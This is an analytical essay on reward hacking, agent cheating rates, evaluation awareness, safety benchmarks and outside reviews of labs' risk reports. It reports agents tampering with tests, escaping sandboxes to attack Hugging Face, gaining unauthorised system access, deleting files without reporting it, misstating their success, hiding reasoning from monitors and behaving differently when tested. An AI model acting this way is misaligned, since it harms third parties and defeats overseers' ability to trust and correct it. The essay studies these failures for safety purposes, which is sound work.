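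This answers the objection in principle, but it doesn't show that the CoinRun agent had a goal in any strong sense. Langosco and colleagues wrote the rules for the grid paths themselves, and the calculation becomes impractical in larger environments. They also found a mismatch between the CoinRun agent's critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead, and its actor, which chooses the moves. The critic gave high estimates at the end of a level whether or not the level contained a coin. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor's moves took the agent through it in all 114 trials. "Move right" describes what the agent did, but the network may have had no single goal. Langosco and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate the learned optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues had worried about.

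### Flaws in the reward

The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. Nobody can write such a reward for most useful work, so developers reward something they can measure, such as passing a set of software tests or pleasing a user. Reward hacking means getting a high score from a training signal or test without doing the intended task. The network that played Atari Pinball by nudging the table is an early example. Geirhos and colleagues connected reward hacking with shortcut learning in 2020.

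Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly after the shift even by the reward it trained on, whereas a reward hacker scores well by that reward. Because the flaw is in the reward itself, reward hacking doesn't need a distribution shift and can begin during training. Neither an i.i.d. test nor an out-of-distribution test will reveal it if the test uses the same flawed scoring. Training on more varied levels taught the agent to collect the coin, but more varied tasks won't help if a program gets full marks for exploiting a flaw in the test.

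*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term more broadly. It counts the networks that recognised hospitals instead of pneumonia as reward hackers, because accuracy on a set of X-rays was a proxy for the ability to diagnose. The comparison shows what the failures have in common but obscures a practical difference. Data from new hospitals exposed the networks' failure because the X-ray labels were largely a fair measure of the task, whereas a scorer that accepts fake solutions will keep accepting them in any setting.

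A reward can also contain a spurious correlation. In 2026 several versions of ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to Rogero's summary of OpenAI's explanation, the company had trained a reward model, a network that scores answers, to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The models learned to mention them, and OpenAI used some of the resulting text to train further models, which strengthened the habit.

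Coding agents have found more serious loopholes. Some write the expected test answers into their programs, and others tamper with the tests. In experiments by the evaluation group METR in 2025, a model cheated in 80% of attempts. The rate was 95% when METR told it to use only methods the task's designer had likely intended, and still 80% when METR told it not to cheat. Unlike a classifier that relies on grass because it was never given a definition of a cow, this model cheated despite a plain instruction, so a vague description of the task is not enough to explain its behaviour.

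A model may also learn more than one trick. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, gave OpenAI's model o3 additional training on statements about what users, developers and the grading program each preferred. They wanted to see what o3 would do when human instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences. It strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as its training progressed. If a model has learned to look for whatever raises its score, closing one loophole leaves that tendency in place. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen models saw something similar when they blocked certain ways of fetching material from the code-sharing site GitHub and their agents tried other commands.

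In July 2026, OpenAI agents running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and benchmarks, in search of a better score. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages in which they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. The agents showed considerable skill but failed at the intended task, which is what people who treat distribution shift as a problem of goals had warned about. But the cause was closer to a flawed reward than to an unfamiliar setting.

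### From cheating to broader misbehaviour

Reward hacking is harder to contain if it spreads beyond the task with the loophole, and there is evidence that it can. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. According to Rogero, the rates of deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research all increased drastically.

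Anthropic tried to remove the misbehaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people rate highly. The misbehaviour disappeared from casual chats but persisted in more complex tasks.

A stranger remedy, inoculation prompting, was more successful. During training, the developers tell the model that reward hacking is allowed. The model may still exploit a loophole and get the reward, but it is then following instructions. Rogero writes that researchers do not understand well why this works. One plausible explanation is that a rewarded cheat, like most training examples, fits more than one rule. A model that cheats against its instructions may learn to break rules whenever that earns reward, which is consistent with sabotage, while one that cheats with permission may learn only to do what its instructions allow. If this is right, the spread of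 misbehaviour is another case of underspecification, and the prompt changes which rule best fits the training.

The remedy has gaps, and Anthropic recommends it as one defence among several. Jan Dubiński and colleagues reported in a 2026 paper, cited by Rogero, that common remedies can hide the wider misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. Developers can also use a second AI system to check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. This helps to detect reward hacking, but if developers make the checker's verdict part of the reward, the model may learn to disguise its reasoning and keep cheating.

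Some of the same behaviour has appeared outside training. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards for an evaluation, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and another that a British government institute reported, partly to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". The incidents resemble what one would expect from the 2025 study, but they do not show that cheating in training was the cause.

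### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan compared 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

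| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. It shows that developers can build a capable agent that doesn't cheat often on these tasks. Models from the same company also differ widely, so something developers do, or something about the particular model, must matter a great deal. The comparison can't isolate the cause, because the models differ in size, age and training all at once.

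Small differences mean much less. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate on such tasks could be close to GPT-6.2 Sol's or Gemini 4 Neon's.

How often a model cheats also depends on the tasks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of AISI's capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from AISI's cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be chance. Yet on METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same way. Rogero writes that models that do not cheat on standard tasks may start again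 on harder versions, and that studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more.

Other agents can also change the rate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had worked, 94% of teammates cheated too, and 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. On new problems, with no teammates' work to look at, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat succeed, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A model's low rate when working alone may therefore be a poor guide to its rate in a team.

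Even if models behave in tests as they do in ordinary use, a company cannot use these rates to predict how often its own agents will cheat, because testers choose scenarios that offer an opportunity to cheat. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions instead. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert. These figures are not comparable with Gray Swan's, because Zhang counted only severe cases of particular behaviours, and many of the tasks may have given the agent no reason to cheat.

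## Do safety tests repeat the pattern?

Gray Swan's cheating rates give developers a number to lower, much as ImageNet-C did with error rates on blurred photographs. If the whole field tends to absorb anomalies into benchmarks, the same should happen in safety research. Researchers would turn each kind of misbehaviour into a score, developers would improve the score, and people would take the improvement as proof that the model was safe. That mistake would do more harm in safety research than in image recognition, because an agent may have access to a company's computers.

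### Criteria that people have to settle

Lotfi and colleagues think that benchmarks are riskier in safety research than in capabilities research. People dispute and revise the standards for whether a system is aligned, interpretable or safe, and have to settle them by deliberation, whereas whether a photograph contains a bird or who has won a game of Go does not depend on who is judging. A safety benchmark written before those standards are settled will speed up progress towards whichever definition caught on first. Developers already optimise several proxies for safety, including how often a model refuses requests and how highly people or other models rate its answers. Lotfi and colleagues argue that decades of use have shown that capability scores correlate with real progress, but that nobody has shown the same for safety scores.

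One of their examples can be made exact. They cite a 2017 proof by Alexandra Chouldechova that several common criteria of fairness are incompatible under reasonable assumptions. Suppose a program flags people it expects to commit another crime. Let p be the share of a group who do reoffend, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. The share of harmless people it flags is then

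FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

Suppose a program flags people it predicts will reoffend, and it is used on two groups of 100 people, with 50 reoffenders in the first and 20 in the second. In both groups, 80% of the people flagged go on to reoffend, and the program misses 20% of reoffenders. It then wrongly flags 10 of the 50 non-reoffenders in the first group (20%) and 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). Better training cannot make all three measures equal across the groups unless the program stops flagging non-reoffenders, so anyone who builds a benchmark from one of these measures has already decided which error matters most.

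But Lotfi and colleagues distinguish too sharply between capability and safety. Capability tests also depend on human decisions, since grass is a spurious cue only if the task is to recognise cows wherever they stand. And some safety questions have a factual answer. If an agent deletes another team's file, a tester can find the deletion in the computer's records and count it as reliably as a wrong label on a photograph.

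Most claims about safety mix facts with standards. A test can record what an agent did, but someone has to decide whether the agent was allowed to do it. Predicting whether it would do the same elsewhere is a problem of distribution shift. The warning about early proxies therefore applies most to broad scores, such as a single number for "alignment", and least to counts of specific acts.

Lotfi and colleagues consider the objection that safety needs more measurement. They agree that researchers should develop safety metrics, but they don't want the field to use a metric to decide which research survives before anyone has checked that the metric tracks the goal. They also point out that regulators have begun to build benchmark practices into rules for AI, and that legal standards are much harder to revise than a research community's habits.

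### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety benchmark is of little use for tracking safety research if it measures the same thing as an ordinary capability test. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested for this across dozens of models. It summarised each model's results on common capability tests in one number, then measured how closely that number correlated with the model's safety scores. Many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and with the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as an advance in safety, which is what the title refers to.

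Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions, tracked capability closely, as did scores on tests of knowledge about ethics. Scores on tests of what a model tends to do, such as whether it flatters users or makes harmful choices in a text game, tracked capability much less. On tests of hazardous knowledge, more capable models scored as less safe because they know more that could be misused.

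The reasoning resembles the calculation of effective robustness in image recognition, which asks how much better a model does under shift than its ordinary accuracy predicts. Suppose that models' safety scores on some test lie close to the line

safety = 20 + 0.8 · capability

A new model with a capability score of 75 should then get 80 for safety without any special effort. If it gets 82, only the extra 2 points could be evidence that safety work helped.

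A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better off whatever the cause. *Safetywashing* proposes defining safety research as work on goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". That rule is sensible for choosing what to research but less suitable for deciding whether a model is safe to use, because a property that improves with capability may still be essential. A correlation among 2024 models may also not hold for more capable ones.

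Capability alone does not seem to make models work honestly on tasks, since even the newest flagship models sometimes cheated in Gray Swan's comparison. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, leading companies report their capability benchmarks consistently but leave most safety benchmarks blank. Companies can hardly be competing on safety scores they don't publish, as they do on capability scores, which counts against a simple version of the absorption view. But the missing scores also leave outsiders with less evidence.

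### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which means it can detect the distribution shift between tests and ordinary use. Suppose one model behaves well everywhere and another behaves well only in what looks like a test. They will get the same score on every test the second model recognises, so adding more tests of that kind would not distinguish them. In the same way, "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward in CoinRun.

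Learning theory shows how much a recognisable test can guarantee. Let P be the distribution of test situations and Q the distribution of situations in ordinary use. If a model's behaviour depends only on the situation, its rate of misbehaviour in use is at most its rate in tests plus TV(P, Q), the total variation distance between the two. That distance also limits how well anyone can tell them apart. For an equal mixture of tests and ordinary situations,

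best possible accuracy = (1 + TV(P, Q)) / 2

If a model can tell tests from real use 80% of the time, the distance between them must be at least 0.6. A misbehaviour rate of 1% in tests then cannot guarantee a rate below 61% in use. This is a worst case. The real difference could be zero, because a model may recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, but the tests alone cannot show that it does.

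Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83 and people had 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both were better at spotting tests in transcripts of an agent carrying out a task than in transcripts of a conversation. The models were told to consider whether they were looking at a test, so the result doesn't measure how often they would think of it unprompted.

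Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, gives some evidence about that. In about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed activity inside the network that was associated with recognising tests, and misbehaviour became somewhat more common in some of the trials. Pfungst used the same logic when he put blinders on Hans to see whether removing the suspected cue would change the horse's behaviour. The result suggests that recognising tests had improved some of the model's scores, though suppressing activity in a network may also have other effects.

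The problem was still open in 2026. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) worried that evaluation awareness weakened the company's alignment tests. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave as one of its limitations that such awareness might be more common than the company believed.

Testers can respond by making tests more realistic and checking the result with measurements like Needham and colleagues'. They can also study ordinary use, as Zhang did with real coding sessions. This removes the difference between test and use, but it finds misbehaviour only after it has happened, and rare events may not appear in the sample.

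### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The *Risk Report* divides Anthropic's argument about misalignment into eight claims. One is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act undetected. Others are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. Anthropic supports this last claim with its alignment tests, its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misaligned models, and an examination of how it trained the models in question. Further claims concern the safeguards that would limit the damage if a model misbehaved. Anthropic therefore doesn't rest its case on a benchmark score, whereas in the third step of the absorption argument researchers take a high score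 as sufficient proof.

Anthropic's conclusions became less favourable. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", as one commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out.

METR assessed the misalignment argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect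 a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review.

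METR's reason for agreeing matters because, if a model is safe only because it can't do much harm, the evidence for its safety doesn't carry over to a more capable model. *Safetywashing* warned about scores that improve as models become more capable, whereas an assurance based on limited capability gets weaker. Capability is also becoming harder to measure. According to the commentary on the report, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research and development had saturated, so they could no longer show the limits of the models' abilities.

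METR also reviewed Anthropic's arguments about that second danger, that AI might automate research, including research on AI itself. Its first review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, covers the company's February 2026 report. METR returned to the subject in November 2026 with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

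| Anthropic's report | Danger | Anthropic's rating | METR's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Automated research | Very low | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| August 2026 | Misalignment | Low | Probably low, mainly because capabilities were limited |
| August 2026 | Automated research | Low | Low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

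None of these assessments found that Anthropic's models were dangerous. METR repeatedly objected that the evidence did not support as much confidence as the company expressed. Critics of benchmarks make the same objection to inferring an ability from a score. In this case, an outside organization was checking the inference before anything had gone badly wrong.

### Failures that stopped work

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are harder to fit into the absorption view, because the company stopped work after several failures. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that in August the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern: the attack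 on Hugging Face by agents trying to improve a benchmark score, and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability.

A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company had also disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation.

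In the same period OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Reuters (September 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it had shown more deception in tests and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Jain said that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. A tester can record what a persistent agent does, but deciding when persistence becomes disobedience takes the sort of judgement that Lotfi and colleagues had in mind.

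The shelved release is the better evidence that safety tests can do more than produce scores to improve, because the company gave up a planned release over an unwelcome test result. The pauses followed incidents, so they show that OpenAI took failures seriously but not that its tests would have caught them. Outside pressure may have contributed to all three decisions. Beaumont notes that the delay came amid a wider industry push to slow down, and a day before AI executives were due to meet the American president.

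OpenAI's response partly followed the earlier pattern. In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison. The company may have corrected the tendency that had worried its testers, or corrected it mainly in situations that resemble tests. The first explanation is more likely than it would be if OpenAI had reported only its own scores, because the scenarios came from Gray Swan. A low cheating rate in ordinary use would be better evidence that the tendency was corrected.

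Other changes did not depend on a score. OpenAI now runs its most advanced training without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test the containment, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures don't explain why the agents overstepped their instructions, so they don't resolve the anomaly the way Clairaut resolved the problem of the moon's perigee. But they limit the harm even if the company has misjudged the model. They are sensible precautions for developers who distrust their own tests. Researchers who believed that a good score proved good behaviour would have had less reason to take them.

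Companies can also explain a failure without questioning their assumptions. Anthropic wrote to the US Congress that incidents in which Claude broke into outsiders' systems were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes this letter in a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin and adds that the company later walked it back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. In the letter, Anthropic treated the incidents as an equipment fault, and a misconfigured test can cause an incident. But the misconfiguration explains only why the model could reach those systems, not why it kept going once it had.

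### Remedies

Lotfi and colleagues want institutions to judge research in several ways. A conference could rank papers once for novelty and once for benchmark performance, then accept the best from each list instead of averaging the two. Organisers could choose at random among papers of nearly equal merit, and treat strong disagreement between reviewers as a sign that a paper may challenge accepted ideas. These changes might protect a new approach to alignment that begins with poor scores, but a company could not use them to decide whether to release a model next month.

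Evaluators can apply the same idea to models by keeping the results of different tests separate. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate, for example, was unremarkable in the AI Security Institute's tests but unusually high in METR's, and an average would hide that difference.

Outside assessors address a different weakness, the developer's interest in the result. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Karl Krall, by contrast, turned down Pfungst's requests to examine his horses.

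But giving an assessor access does not necessarily give the public evidence it can check. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and described what kinds of evidence were missing. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

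A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power require them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that engineers do not face with an aeroplane.

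The main advantage of a safety case is that it must state the assumptions connecting a test result to a conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend a similar procedure for benchmarks, in which researchers define a claim, list the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against each one, and narrow the claim to fit. Anthropic's chain of eight claims follows a similar plan, which allowed METR to identify which parts the conclusion depended on and which were weak. A safety case would be much less useful without an outside reader, because its author usually wants permission to go ahead.

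Studying a model's internals is the only one of these remedies that can distinguish two models that behave identically in every test, such as Kumar and colleagues' two networks that drew the same skull. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment applied this approach to evaluation awareness.

The methods are still unreliable, however. Heatmaps can mislead, and a quantity that researchers can read from a network's activity may not affect its decisions. Researchers get stronger evidence when they change the activity and observe the effect, as Anthropic's researchers did. Even then, they have to know what they are looking for. And if a developer trained a model until its internal readings looked good, those readings would become another score to optimize.
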